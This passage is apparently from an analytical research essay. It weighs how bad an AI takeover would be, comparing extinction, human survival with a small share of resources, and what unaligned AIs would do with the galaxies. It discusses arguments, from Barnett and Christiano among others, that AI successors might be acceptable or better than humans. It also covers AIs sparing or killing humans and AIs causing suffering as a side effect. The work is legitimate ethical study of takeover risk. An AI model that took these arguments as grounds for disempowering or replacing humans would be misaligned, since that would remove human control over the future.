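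One could avoid these conclusions by also limiting how bad a world can be. But in a world already near that limit, further suffering would hardly count, so it could be right to add a vast amount of it for a small amount of good. These objections count heavily against a low ceiling on value, but they don't remove the intuition about gambling away Common-sense utopia. Someone who remains unsure will have to give both views some weight.

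### Counting only the people alive now

All these views count the people who might have lived in the lost galaxies. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create those people is no loss. Bostrom considers this view in the last part of his 2003 paper.

He notes that any action with a large effect on the future also changes which people are born. If humanity had kept the galaxies, different people would have been born, so descendants confined to one star have usually not been harmed by the loss.

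How much present people could lose depends on whether they could live long enough to use the galaxies. If they couldn't, Bostrom reasons, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He calls this a large disaster, but puts it in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. On this assumption, present people would lose nothing if humanity kept only a small share, as long as they lived equally well, because they would never have reached the galaxies.

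But Bostrom thinks it would be rash to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension below 1%. If present people might live for billions of years, the loss depends on how much vast resources could improve their lives. He observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But advanced technology might let people turn resources into greater mental powers and much longer lives, and these benefits might not level off. In that case, even a 1% chance of them would be worth an astronomical amount.

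The disagreement between linear and bounded value therefore also applies to the welfare of one person. On Bostrom's figures for computing power, one star divided equally among eight billion people would give each person the capacity of about 10^15 human brains. The whole endowment would give each person more than a trillion stars. If people shared one star instead of the whole endowment, each would lose almost all of their potential welfare if welfare grows in proportion to resources, but none if it levels off before 10^15 brains.

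In his 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom leaves such possibilities aside and counts years of life. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that death rate they could expect to live for another 1,400 years. If launching it immediately carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

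(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. None of these extra years requires humanity to own a second star.

The risk in this model is the probability of death, not of losing power. Bostrom notes in his conclusions that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so on his assumptions people could plausibly accept even a 100% chance of misalignment. From this perspective, extinction is much worse than disempowerment because of the deaths themselves.

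The comparison also depends on how long any survivors live. Suppose a takeover killed half of humanity, as Greenblatt expects on average. The average for everyone alive today would be 700 years if the survivors could expect 1,400 years each, but only 20 if they could expect their usual 40. Present people would gain on average only if the survivors could expect more than 80 years.

An average doesn't show how unevenly people fare. If 97% of people died immediately and the rest lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, slightly more than 40, but few people would regard this as an improvement.

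Bostrom also considers that extra years may have diminishing value, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. With a typical rate of diminishing value from health economics, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. The acceptable risk in the simple model then falls from 97% to 93%.

He rejects the more extreme idea that a life is full at about seventy and further years add little, which amounts to a bounded view of a single life. He suspects the idea appeals because old age now often brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

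Bostrom claims only that the person-affecting view may be part of a more complex and more plausible view, not that it is correct. The view can change how much worse extinction is than keeping one star. Extinction is barely worse if value is linear and every possible life counts. But if only present people count, extinction may be a disaster, while keeping one star, with good medicine and few deaths, could make their lives better than they are today.

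### What resources do not measure

Imagine two versions of Common-sense utopia around the Sun. In one, humanity could settle the galaxies but has chosen to leave them alone. In the other, AIs own everything else, and people live well only because the AIs allow it. Daily life is equally pleasant in both, but many people would say humans in the second have lost something important.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it. For example, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this account, humans under the protection of all-powerful AIs would be unfree, however well the AIs treated them. Giving them more galaxies wouldn't make them free if the AIs could take the galaxies back.

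Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly suggest that it might be wrong to own a digital being with moral status, even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. If so, it might be equally wrong for AIs to own contented humans.

Autonomy may also be part of a good life. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. This future might lose almost everything of value under *objective list* theories of welfare, which include goods such as knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure, but it need not lose any value under *hedonism*, which counts only good and bad experiences.

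We could include the loss of autonomy in V either by subtracting a fixed amount or by multiplying by a fraction. If value is linear, one star is worth 10^-22, so subtracting even 0.1 would make survival around it worse than extinction, although the people there might be very glad to be alive. Multiplication avoids this problem. If dependence halves the value of each life, one star is worth 0.25 instead of 0.5 on the bounded function, and half of 10^-22 on the linear one. Moorhouse and MacAskill favour a model of this kind, in which the value of the future is a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity.

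It may also matter that humanity continues at all. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how we would react if we learned that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after our own natural deaths. We would lose no years of life, but he thinks many of our projects, such as the search for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless to us. So even people who care only about those now alive have a reason to prefer survival with a small share to extinction. Johann Frick goes further and argues that humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake, apart from the happiness of future people.

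Suppose that humanity's continuation contributes a fixed amount h, which doesn't depend on its share, and that the rest of the value is linear:

V = h + (1 − h)s

If h is 0.001, survival around one star is worth 10^19 times as much as on the purely linear view, but 99.9% of the value is still lost. h could be far smaller. Someone who thinks humanity's continuation is as valuable as good lives around a million stars would set h at 10^-16, which is a million times the linear value of one star but a tiny fraction of the value of the whole endowment.

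The value of humanity's survival may also depend on how much freedom people keep. Descendants who carry on our research, arts and customs would give us much of what Scheffler thinks we care about, but a population that AIs bred in captivity, as we do pandas, might not, even if it lasted for billions of years.

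## What the rest of the resources are worth in other hands

So far we have assumed that the resources humanity loses produce nothing of value. But if AI systems take every star except the Sun, they will probably use the other 10^22 stars for something, and the value of the future then depends almost entirely on how they use them.

### Adding the two parts

Let q be the value that a controller produces from each unit of resources. The best human-directed use scores 1, unused resources score 0 and harmful use scores below 0. If value is linear, the value of the whole future is

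V = s·q(human) + (1 − s)·q(other)

Suppose humans keep one star and use it as well as anyone could. The first term is then 10^-22. If the AIs get even a millionth as much value from each of their stars, the second term is 10^-6, which is 10^16 times as large.

The formula also shows how much humanity's loss of resources matters. Compared with full human control, a future in which humans keep only s is worse by

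(1 − s) × [q(human) − q(other)]

So losing the galaxies is bad only to the extent that humans would have used them better. If humans and AIs would use them equally well, the loss is zero, and if AIs would use them better, it is a gain. Human survival with a share s, compared with extinction at the hands of the same AIs, adds only

s × [q(human) − q(other)]

which is at most about 10^-22 for a single star, unless the AIs' own use of it would be harmful.

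If value isn't linear, the curve applies to the total. With f as any of the curves from the previous section,

V = f(s·q(human) + (1 − s)·q(other))

On these views, returns diminish because the world already contains plenty of good, whoever produced it, so f should take the total as its input and not just the human part. On the bounded function, good human lives around one star are worth 0.5 if the rest of the universe is empty. If AIs produce a millionth of the best possible value from each of their stars, the total is within 10^-16 of the ceiling, and the human star adds only about 10^-32. So a view on which a small share is nearly as good as everything can also imply that human survival adds almost no value.

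This analysis counts benefits equally, no matter who receives them. On a person-affecting view, the AIs' galaxies matter only if they affect people who will exist regardless. Someone who thinks humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake can add the fixed amount h to the value given by the curve.

### How well humans would use the resources

Humans' actual use of the galaxies would probably score less than 1, and it could even score below 0. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine today's world spreading into space unchanged, with its people, farms and wild animals. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. But 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living, and most small wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth. In their model, this future has positive value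 if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative value if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the treatment of animals to improve, but they put more trust in reasoning about what powerful future agents would want. Such agents will probably care about some of the things we care about, or about things we consider neutral. They are very unlikely to value exactly the things we consider bad. This asymmetry suggests that q(human) is positive, but it doesn't show that q(human) is near 1.

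A more hopeful argument comes from the way people spend money as they get richer. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes people whose preferences are *quasilinear*:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. The benefit of personal spending, f, levels off, while the benefit of moral spending, g, keeps growing roughly in proportion to y.

For example, suppose f(x) is the natural logarithm of x and g(y) is y divided by a million. This person cares very little about morality. But after spending a million units on themselves, they get more satisfaction from giving the next unit to a moral cause than from keeping it. If they had a trillion units, they would give away 99.9999% of them. If future people are as rich as the size of the endowment suggests, nearly all resources could go to moral aims even if people are mostly selfish.

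MacAskill and Assadi give several reasons to doubt this. Some selfish desires may never level off, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. In the example, if personal spending kept adding two millionths of a unit of satisfaction per unit spent, the person would never give anything away. Competition for status has a similar effect. One person's desire to be the richest can be satisfied, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

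People could also use their resources for mistaken moral aims, such as building endless temples to their god. Better arguments might not correct these aims, because people can avoid ever hearing arguments they expect would change their minds.

Trade could help even if most people have little interest in morality. One commenter on Barnett's work (discussed below) imagines that people with 10% of the wealth want to do as much good as possible, while the rest compete for status. The status-seekers may want land on Earth or the best-looking stars, and may sell their computing power cheaply. The altruists could then end up with most of the computing power, so q(human) could be much higher than we would expect from their share of wealth.

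### How much better the best uses are

If ordinary uses of resources are nearly as good as the best ones, q(human) will be high even when people make many moral mistakes. MacAskill and Assadi consider the opposite possibility, which they call *extremity of the best*, that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses.

The precise definition of extremity of the best starts from the distribution of how efficiently future civilizations are likely to use resources. It sets aside harmful uses and uses at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of that distribution. Extremity of the best is true if the average value of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average for uses at least 90% as good as the very best.

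They warn that although almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, it doesn't follow that almost all likely uses of matter are. Very few possible arrangements are cars, yet General Motors reliably makes cars.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our perception of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may too. These findings are compatible, because returns could diminish within one kind of experience while the best kinds are far better than the rest. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but still enormously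 better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a choice between two options, either ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience any being could have followed by almost ten years that feel neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so the three days are better if the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times as good as the best human one. They think the ten years are intuitively better, or at least not clearly worse.

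This intuition may reflect a lack of imagination. Evolution also favored extreme pain over equally extreme joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain as much in so short a time. Other kinds of minds might have joys as extreme as our worst pains. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, and they find the question even harder if things other than experiences matter.

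If extremity of the best is true, each q depends mostly on the share of resources the controller devotes to the best use. Suppose that humans devote 5% to it and get a thousandth as much value per unit from the rest. Then q(human) is about 0.05. AIs that devote nothing to the best use, but are otherwise equally efficient, would have a q of 0.001. Humans would therefore produce about 50 times as much value as the AIs from the same resources, despite wasting most of them.

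### A catastrophe of replacement

In Bostrom's astronomical-waste argument, extinction means the loss of nearly all future value. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects that this fits an asteroid much better than AI. An asteroid could leave a lifeless planet, whereas AIs that destroyed humanity would presumably continue to exist, and might build a civilization and colonize the cosmos themselves. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would still be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today.

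Barnett therefore weighs the lives AI could end against the lives it could save. He would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, which would save the lives of 800 million people alive today in expectation, but would reject a ten-year delay that lowered the risk by only one point. The longer delay would save 80 million lives in expectation, but nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die of disease and ageing.

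One commenter replies that this works only if the AIs' future is worth almost exactly as much as the human one, to within one part in a billion. On Barnett's figures, the margin is even narrower. He cites Bostrom's estimate of more than 10^23 future lives, and the eight billion people now alive are less than one part in 12 trillion of that. If the values of the two futures differ by a larger fraction, the difference matters more than the lives of everyone now alive.

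This reply shows that the difference is probably important, but not which future is better. If we had no idea whether humans or AIs would do better, the expected difference would be zero, and present lives could decide the matter. But very little evidence is needed to change this. Suppose that one future is better than the other by a tenth of the total value, and that we think there is a 50.0001% chance that the human one is better. The expected difference is then one five-millionth of the total value, which is still more than two million times the threshold.

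Barnett's better answer is that the difference might not last. If AIs are going to control the future anyway, a delay may only postpone their takeover. People who favour delay would need to show that it puts the world on a permanently better path, and he thinks we would be deeply sceptical of such a claim about housing or health care.

AI may be unusual in this respect. If the first controllers of the galaxies can keep their values from drifting, as Nesov assumes, then who they are and what they want could matter for as long as the stars last. But it doesn't follow that a particular delay would lead to better controllers.

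### Why AIs might produce almost nothing of value

The standard reason for giving AIs a q near zero is that we get very little of what we value unless someone deliberately tries to produce it. In the comments on Barnett's earlier post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, one critic argues that nearly all future moral value will come from deliberate attempts to create it, and that value arising as a side effect of economic production will be negligible. The critic adds that even an AI trying to create experiences that are good by its own standards might produce much less value by ours from the same amount of computation, and that it could easily be 100 times less.

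Paul Christiano similarly wouldn't expect a significant amount of value to arise by accident. Suppose an AI wants to make as many copies as possible of some object, and the objects turn out to be conscious and have good experiences. Nobody would be designing them to have the best possible experiences, so he still wouldn't expect much value.

Another reason is that the AIs might not be conscious. Bostrom has described such a future as a "Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this fear is confused, because it assumes without justification that biological matter has some special quality computers can't reproduce.

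If an AI controls the resources, the value of the far future depends mostly on the AI's goals rather than on whether it is conscious, because the beings in control need not be the ones whose lives make the future good. Christiano distinguishes between an AI whose welfare matters and an AI whose goals we would be happy to see fulfilled. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still fill the galaxies with something worthless, while an unconscious AI could fill them with flourishing people.

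Barnett's main complaint in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is that people imagine the wrong kind of AI. He suspects many think of the *paperclip maximizer*, a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips. Real AIs learn from human data, so he expects them to share our broad moral concepts, though not necessarily our exact preferences. He also argues that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much happiness as one that makes someone else happy for moral reasons.

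The critic answers that selfish agents would create far fewer happy beings than agents who wanted to create as many as possible. The critic also expects AIs trained by current methods to want certain outcomes in the world rather than good experiences for themselves. If so, even selfish AIs might produce little happiness.

### Why their value might be substantial

If forced to guess, Christiano would say that unaligned AIs, which don't try to do what humans want, would recover about 25% of the expected value we lose by building them. That would make q(other) about a quarter of q(human). He added that more thought could lower his estimate to 0% or raise it above 90%.

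He doesn't think that we should be happy with whatever our AI "descendants" choose to do. That view comes from comparing AIs to children, but he thinks we could just as well compare them to corporations. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing some strange equivalent of profit. This might be good, but that is hardly obvious.

Still, he thinks at least some unaligned AIs would be *good successors*. He would rather give a good successor control of the world than take a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction leaves nothing of value, this implies that a good successor would produce at least 90% as much value as aligned AI. He estimates that the average unaligned AI would produce far less than that.

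He argues mainly from the golden rule. Most people would hesitate to ruin an alien civilization for their own benefit, and an unaligned AI may be like an alien civilization that we have the power to prevent. To make the comparison closer, he imagines a deliberately implausible way of building AI. We would simulate the evolution of a civilization, test whether its members would hand their world to a civilization they had simulated rather than risk extinction, and give them ours if they would. If every kind civilization did this, they would all swap worlds instead of each running a 10% risk of extinction. The tests would keep unkind civilizations from taking advantage of the rest.

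One reader objects that we would trust such a civilization only because we expect its values to be close enough to ours. That seems right, and it limits what the example shows. Evolution in a realistic environment might produce beings who love their children and keep their promises. We can't assume the same of AIs trained to complete tasks, even if they learned language from such beings' writing.

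It may also be hard to tell which AIs would be good successors. Christiano worries that companies will build AIs that are better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubts their goodness looks like a monster. He would prefer aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that is probably good, because aligned AI would give people more time to reflect before deciding who should inherit the galaxies.

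### Why AIs might do better than humans

Barnett argues that unaligned AIs could use the resources better than humans, at least by the standards of total utilitarianism. Few humans are utilitarians, so AIs wouldn't have to be very moral to do better. He sees no reason to think consciousness is rare, so AIs may well have it and care about it. They might also be more conscious than humans. Aligned AI could make a small human population extremely rich. Unaligned AIs might instead create a much larger population with less wealth per head, which total utilitarians would often prefer.

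A commenter called Rohin responds with a simple model. In it, there are a million possible sets of values that all use human moral concepts, and one of them is yours. Humans hold a random selection of these sets, which includes yours because you are human, while AIs hold another random selection that might not include yours.

Suppose humans and AIs each hold 100 sets of values and divide their resources equally among them, and that resources devoted to other values are worthless to you. Humans then devote 1% of their resources to your values. There is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AIs hold your values at all, so the expected share of their resources devoted to your values is 0.0001%. By your standards, human control is 10,000 times better, even though humans waste 99% of what they have.

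The size of this advantage depends on how much you value other people's aims. If resources devoted to other values are half as good by your standards, humans and AIs score almost the same, at 0.505 and 0.5000005. Someone who accepts extremity of the best should therefore care much more about who controls the future than someone who thinks many different futures would be almost equally good.

Barnett's critic also expects thoughtful humans to agree more as they reflect, and expects less agreement between humans and AIs. Barnett asks why humans would be more inclined to reflect than AIs. His question is fair, since neither side can yet say what humans or AIs would want after a million years of thought. But a small minority of humans with the right aims, and the freedom to trade, could raise q(human) a great deal, so the comparison shouldn't rest on how moral the average human is. To do better,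 AIs would need a similar minority or one dominant AI with good aims.

### When the rest is worse than nothing

Suppose humans live as well as possible around the Sun, and AIs fill one other star system with lives that are as bad as the human ones are good. If value is linear and the AIs leave every other star unused, the value of the two systems cancels out, and the future is no better than an empty universe. If a third star system were as bad as the second, extinction with nobody left to use the stars would have been better.

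An AI could cause suffering on a large scale without being cruel. Animals probably evolved to feel pain because it guides their behaviour, and a superintelligence that needed vast numbers of simpler minds to work for it might give them something like pain for the same reason. Humans feel empathy partly because their ancestors depended on each other, but an AI with no rivals might have no such reason to care about its workers. The amount of suffering would depend on which systems can suffer. An indifferent AI would be more likely to create many such systems if very simple programs can suffer, but suffering might be rare if it requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

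The asymmetry that Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe is somewhat reassuring because few agents would want suffering for its own sake, but it is less reassuring about suffering as a side effect. People built factory farms because they wanted meat, and the animals suffer as a result. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the expected harm in the future comes from indifferent or malicious agents. They also think space colonization by uncontrolled AI could be worse than colonization by humans and their descendants.

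Human control doesn't rule this out either, as factory farms show. Some people hold that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. By their standards, almost any civilization that spreads through space could have a negative q, so they might prefer an empty universe to one that most people would call a great success.

### When nobody is left on Earth

If an asteroid or a plague kills everyone, no AI takes over the resources humanity would have used, but alien civilizations could eventually claim many of them. If they claim a fraction r, the value of the future after such an extinction is r·q(alien) instead of 0.

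*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a 2025 forum post, estimates r from models by Finnveden (2019) and Cook (2022). In both models, life must pass through a series of unlikely steps to produce a spacefaring civilization, which then expands and claims everything it can reach first. The models assign probabilities to how common such civilizations are, given that we don't see any. If they are common, they will take most of what humanity leaves behind, and if they are rare, most of it will go unused.

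The post averages over crowded and empty universes to get a single figure, giving more weight to those where our decisions matter more. The weights depend on which decision theory is used. According to *causal decision theory*, we should consider only what our actions cause. Universes where humanity has few or no rivals then get more weight, because humanity can claim the most resources there, and this makes r low.

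According to *evidential decision theory*, we should also consider what our actions tell us about things we can't influence. If the universe is large enough, it contains exact copies of us who make the same decisions we do. Universes with more civilizations tend to contain more copies, so on this view we should give crowded universes more weight. This effect has a limit, because our copies, like us, see no aliens, which is unlikely in a very crowded universe.

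| Decision theory | Resources recovered (Finnveden's model) | Resources recovered (Cook's model) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Probably under 1% | Probably under 50% |
| Evidential, counting only exact copies | 64% | 84% |

The post describes its main claim as mostly incorrect under causal decision theory. The 84% figure is also approximate, because it comes from measuring areas on one of Cook's charts. Aliens might not arrive for tens of billions of years, and some stars would burn out in that time. Roughly adjusting for this lowers the figure to about 79%. However, Earth should remain habitable for another one or two billion years, so another intelligent species might evolve here and colonize space in humanity's place. That possibility doesn't depend on aliens or evidential decision theory.

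If aliens would use resources as well as humans and would recover 84% of them, an extinction that leaves nobody behind would lose only 16% as much value as usually estimated. One commenter doubts that aliens would use them as well, because people can steer humanity's future towards the outcomes they think best but can't control what aliens do, and the best futures may be far better than middling ones. The author replies that the claim is about the average value of human and alien civilizations, not our control over them, and that we know too little to say which average is higher.

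Without evidence about aliens, we can reasonably start by assuming that they would do about as well as an average human civilization. But if we can make humanity's future better than average, we should expect q(human) to be higher than q(alien). We also know more about what humans value than about what aliens value, which favours humans further if we judge by our own values.

Alien civilizations also change the comparison between AI takeover and other catastrophes. An AI that expands from Earth takes galaxies that aliens would otherwise have used. If the AI produces nothing of value and the aliens would have produced something, extinction by asteroid is better than extinction by AI. One of Christiano's readers makes the same point about nuclear war. On the linear view, even if such an AI let humans keep a single star, the outcome would be worse for the universe than an asteroid that killed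 everyone, although far better for the people who survived.

### What survival reveals about the AIs

Human survival may matter more as evidence about the AI's values than for the value of the star humans keep. An AI that lets humans live probably has better values, on average, than one that kills them, so it will probably also do better things with the rest of the galaxies.

Suppose that in 20 of 100 possible takeovers, the AI has fairly good values and q(other) is 0.5, and in the other 80 it produces nothing of value. Suppose also that the better AIs spare humans in 19 of their 20 cases, and the others in 48 of their 80. If humans survive, there is a 19 in 67 chance that the AI is one of the better ones, so the expected value of q(other) is about 0.14. If humans die, the chance is only 1 in 33, and the expected value is about 0.015. On these invented figures, the rest of the universe is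 worth about nine times as much when humans survive.

The inference depends on why the AI spares people. If it does so because it hopes for a reward from aliens or suspects that it is in a simulation, we learn about its bargaining position but very little about its values. Even if it really cares about humans, it may care too little for us to infer much. An AI that gives up one part in 60 billion of its resources to keep people alive could use all the rest for something worthless.

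An AI could also care only about humans. It might protect everyone on Earth but not care whether the digital minds that work for it suffer. It might even value the survival of the species but not whether people live good lives. One of Christiano's readers suggests that such an AI could preserve humans most efficiently by keeping them unconscious in containers spread across the universe.

The inference can fail in the other direction too. A strictly total utilitarian AI might kill eight billion people to reach a few more galaxies, then fill billions of galaxies with happy lives. Its q could be close to 1, even though most people would consider the killing monstrous.

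Human survival can be evidence that an AI has good values without causing it to have them. If people found a way to threaten or pay an uncaring AI into leaving them alone, they would save their lives and keep their star, but the AI would still do whatever it had planned with the other galaxies.

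## Calculating the expected loss

We can now work out an expected loss from Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates, which together gave a 5.5% chance of extinction and a 16.5% chance that some humans survive an AI takeover with a small share. Suppose that the survivors keep two galaxies, or s = 10^-10, and that the rest of the resources produce nothing of value. Suppose also that in the other 78% of cases humans control everything and use it well. If v is the value of keeping two galaxies, on the scale where extinction is 0 and the whole endowment is 1, the expected loss is

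0.055 × 1 + 0.165 × (1 − v)

The table also gives the loss if 90% of takeovers kill everyone, instead of Greenblatt's 25%:

| View | Expected loss if 25% of takeovers kill everyone | Expected loss if 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Square root | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Logarithmic | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Bounded | 0.055 | 0.20 |

The share of takeovers that end in extinction hardly changes the expected loss on the linear and square-root views, but on the bounded view the loss is almost four times as large if most takeovers kill everyone.

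### Two actions compared

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. Action A moves 10 percentage points of probability from extinction to survival with two galaxies. Action B moves 1 point from survival with two galaxies to control of everything. Their gains are

A: 0.10 × v

B: 0.01 × (1 − v)

As before, v is 10^-10 on the linear view and 10^-5 on the square-root view. The other two views, with k = 10^-22, need more exact values than the earlier table gave:

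- Logarithmic: v = ln(1 + 10^12) ÷ ln(1 + 10^22) ≈ 12 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.545
- Bounded: v = 10^-10 ÷ (10^-10 + 10^-22) ≈ 1 − 10^-12

| View | Gain from A | Gain from B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.10 × 10^-10 = 10^-11 | 0.01 × (1 − 10^-10) ≈ 0.01 | B, by a factor of 10^9 |
| Square root | 0.10 × 10^-5 = 10^-6 | 0.01 × (1 − 10^-5) ≈ 0.01 | B, by a factor of 10^4 |
| Logarithmic | 0.10 × 0.545 = 0.0545 | 0.01 × 0.455 = 0.00455 | A, by a factor of 12 |
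| Bounded | 0.10 × (1 − 10^-12) ≈ 0.1 | 0.01 × 10^-12 = 10^-14 | A, by a factor of 10^13 |

On the linear view, no version of action A could compete with action B. Even if A turned certain extinction into certain survival with two galaxies, it would gain only 10^-10. B would gain as much by shifting a hundred-millionth of a percentage point of probability.

If A moves a points and B moves b points, A is better whenever v is greater than b ÷ (a + b). If a is 10 and b is 1, the threshold is 1/11, so a person only needs to decide whether the small share is worth more than an eleventh of everything, without settling on an exact curve. To reach that value, humanity would have to keep 1.8 billion galaxies on the linear view, about 165 million galaxies on the square-root view, about a hundred star systems on the logarithmic view, and a tenth of a star system on the bounded view.

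Distant populations can reverse the bounded result. If they produce as much good as humanity could with the whole endowment, v is only 2 × 10^-10, and B becomes better by a factor of 500 million.

These figures give no special weight to people alive today. Action A saves 800 million of them in expectation, while B saves nobody. A is therefore better on a person-affecting view, unless people alive today would benefit greatly from extra galaxies.

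### When the AIs' galaxies count

Now suppose that the remainder has some value. AIs that spare humans achieve a q of 0.3 with their galaxies, AIs that kill humans achieve 0.1, and humans would achieve 1. On the linear view, the two futures are worth

Survival: 10^-10 × 1 + (1 − 10^-10) × 0.3 ≈ 0.3

Extinction: 0.1

The two values differ by 0.2, which is two billion times the value of what humans do with their own two galaxies. If saving humanity were worth 0.2, action A would gain 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, and action B would gain 0.01 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.007. A would then be almost three times as good as B, even on the linear view.

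But A gains 0.02 only if it works by giving the AIs better values. If A instead builds shelters the AIs can't reach, q stays at 0.1 in the cases where the shelters save humanity, and the gain is

0.10 × 10^-10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9 × 10^-12

plus the lives of the people saved. By this measure B is better than A by a factor of nearly a billion.

In 75 of 100 hypothetical takeovers, the AIs spare humans and achieve a q of 0.3. In the other 25, they achieve a q of 0.1 and would kill everyone without the shelters. The average q is 0.25. If the shelters save humans in 10 of those 25 cases, humans survive in 85 cases instead of 75. The average q among cases with survivors falls from 0.3 to about 0.276, because the 10 added cases each have a q of only 0.1. The average over all 100 takeovers is still 0.25.

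A formula from *Beyond Existential Risk* shows where the apparent gain goes. MacAskill and Assadi use it to separate an action's effect on the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from its effect on how good the future is if humanity avoids one. It works equally well for surviving a takeover. Let p be the chance that humans survive, and let K be how much better the future is, on average, when they do. With 0 for the situation without the action and 1 for the situation with it, the total gain is

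(p1 − p0) × K0 + p1 × (K1 − K0)

The shelters raise p from 0.75 to 0.85. They also lower K from 0.2 to about 0.176, because the added survivors live under worse AIs. The first term is 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the second is 0.85 × (0.176 − 0.2), or about −0.02. The two terms cancel, apart from the tiny gain from the human share. Calculating only the first term treats survival as the cause of the AIs' good values, but in this example it is only evidence of them.

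Many real actions would fall in between. Training might make an AI care about humans just enough to spare them, while improving its other values only slightly. Such an AI would probably be more like the AIs that kill humans than like the average AI that spares them. If its q rises from 0.1 to 0.12, A gains 0.002, which is less than B's 0.007. A would beat B only if the AIs it influences ended up with a q above 0.17.

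The remainder has an even larger effect on the bounded view, where the curve applies to the total amount of good:

| Action | Gain on the linear view | Gain on the bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| A, by giving the AIs better values | 0.02 | 7 × 10^-23 |
| A, without changing the AIs' values | 9 × 10^-12 | 9 × 10^-32 |
| B | 0.007 | 2 × 10^-24 |

When the remainder was assumed to be worthless, the bounded view favoured A by a factor of 10^13. Now it favours B by a factor of about 26 million if A leaves the AIs' values unchanged. But the total is already so near the ceiling that every gain in the bounded column is tiny, so someone who held this view would probably choose between the actions on other grounds, such as the 800 million lives.

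### Other mistakes that change the answer

Mistaking evidence for an effect overstated A's gain by a factor of about two billion. Four other mistakes are common in these calculations.

The value of a future in which humans go extinct depends on the cause, although people often use a single number for it. Suppose value is linear in resources, and an action moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to full human control. The action gains 0.01 of the value of full human control if the stars would otherwise have gone unused. It gains 0.009 if AIs would have used them to produce a tenth as much value as humans would, and only 0.0016 if aliens would have recovered 84% of them and used them as well as humans.

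Losing a large fraction of what humanity would have used can also be a small loss in absolute terms. Suppose humanity would have used only a thousandth of the endowment and loses 99% of that. Preventing the loss preserves 0.00099 of the endowment. Preventing a 1% loss when humanity would have used everything preserves 0.01, about ten times as much. Bostrom similarly argues in *Infinite Ethics* that the absolute difference an act makes is what matters morally, however small a part of the universe it affects. The Holocaust would still have destroyed millions of lives even if a hundred thousand other planets had suffered holocausts of their own.

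The calculation can count the deaths of people now alive twice or not at all. Survivors' future lives are already part of v, so subtracting eight billion deaths from the value of extinction would count the same lost lives again. But a takeover that kills four billion people and leaves the others two galaxies has the same s as one that kills nobody and leaves humanity two galaxies, so the formula leaves out those four billion deaths. Someone who thinks that killing a person is worse than the loss of that person's future happiness should add a separate term for deaths and apply it to every outcome in which people die.

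Finally, the correct method is to find the value of each possible share and then average those values. Averaging the shares first gives the wrong answer unless value is linear. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of getting everything and otherwise goes extinct. Its average share is 1%, and the expected value is 0.01 on every view, because the only possible values are 0 and 1. Putting that average share into the square-root function gives 0.1, which is ten times too high. The logarithmic function gives 0.91, and the bounded function gives almost 1.

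### Dividing belief between two views

Suppose again that the remainder is worthless, and that someone thinks the linear and bounded views are equally likely to be right. B's gain is 10^9 times A's on the linear view, and A's gain is 10^13 times B's on the bounded view. A's larger factor doesn't show that A is better overall, because each factor compares two gains on the same view and doesn't measure how much is at stake on one view compared with the other.

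One approach is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. We multiply an action's value on each moral view by the probability of that view, add the results, and choose the action with the highest total. Philosophers call this *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*. It requires a common scale for comparing value across the views, and *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) explains why finding one is hard.

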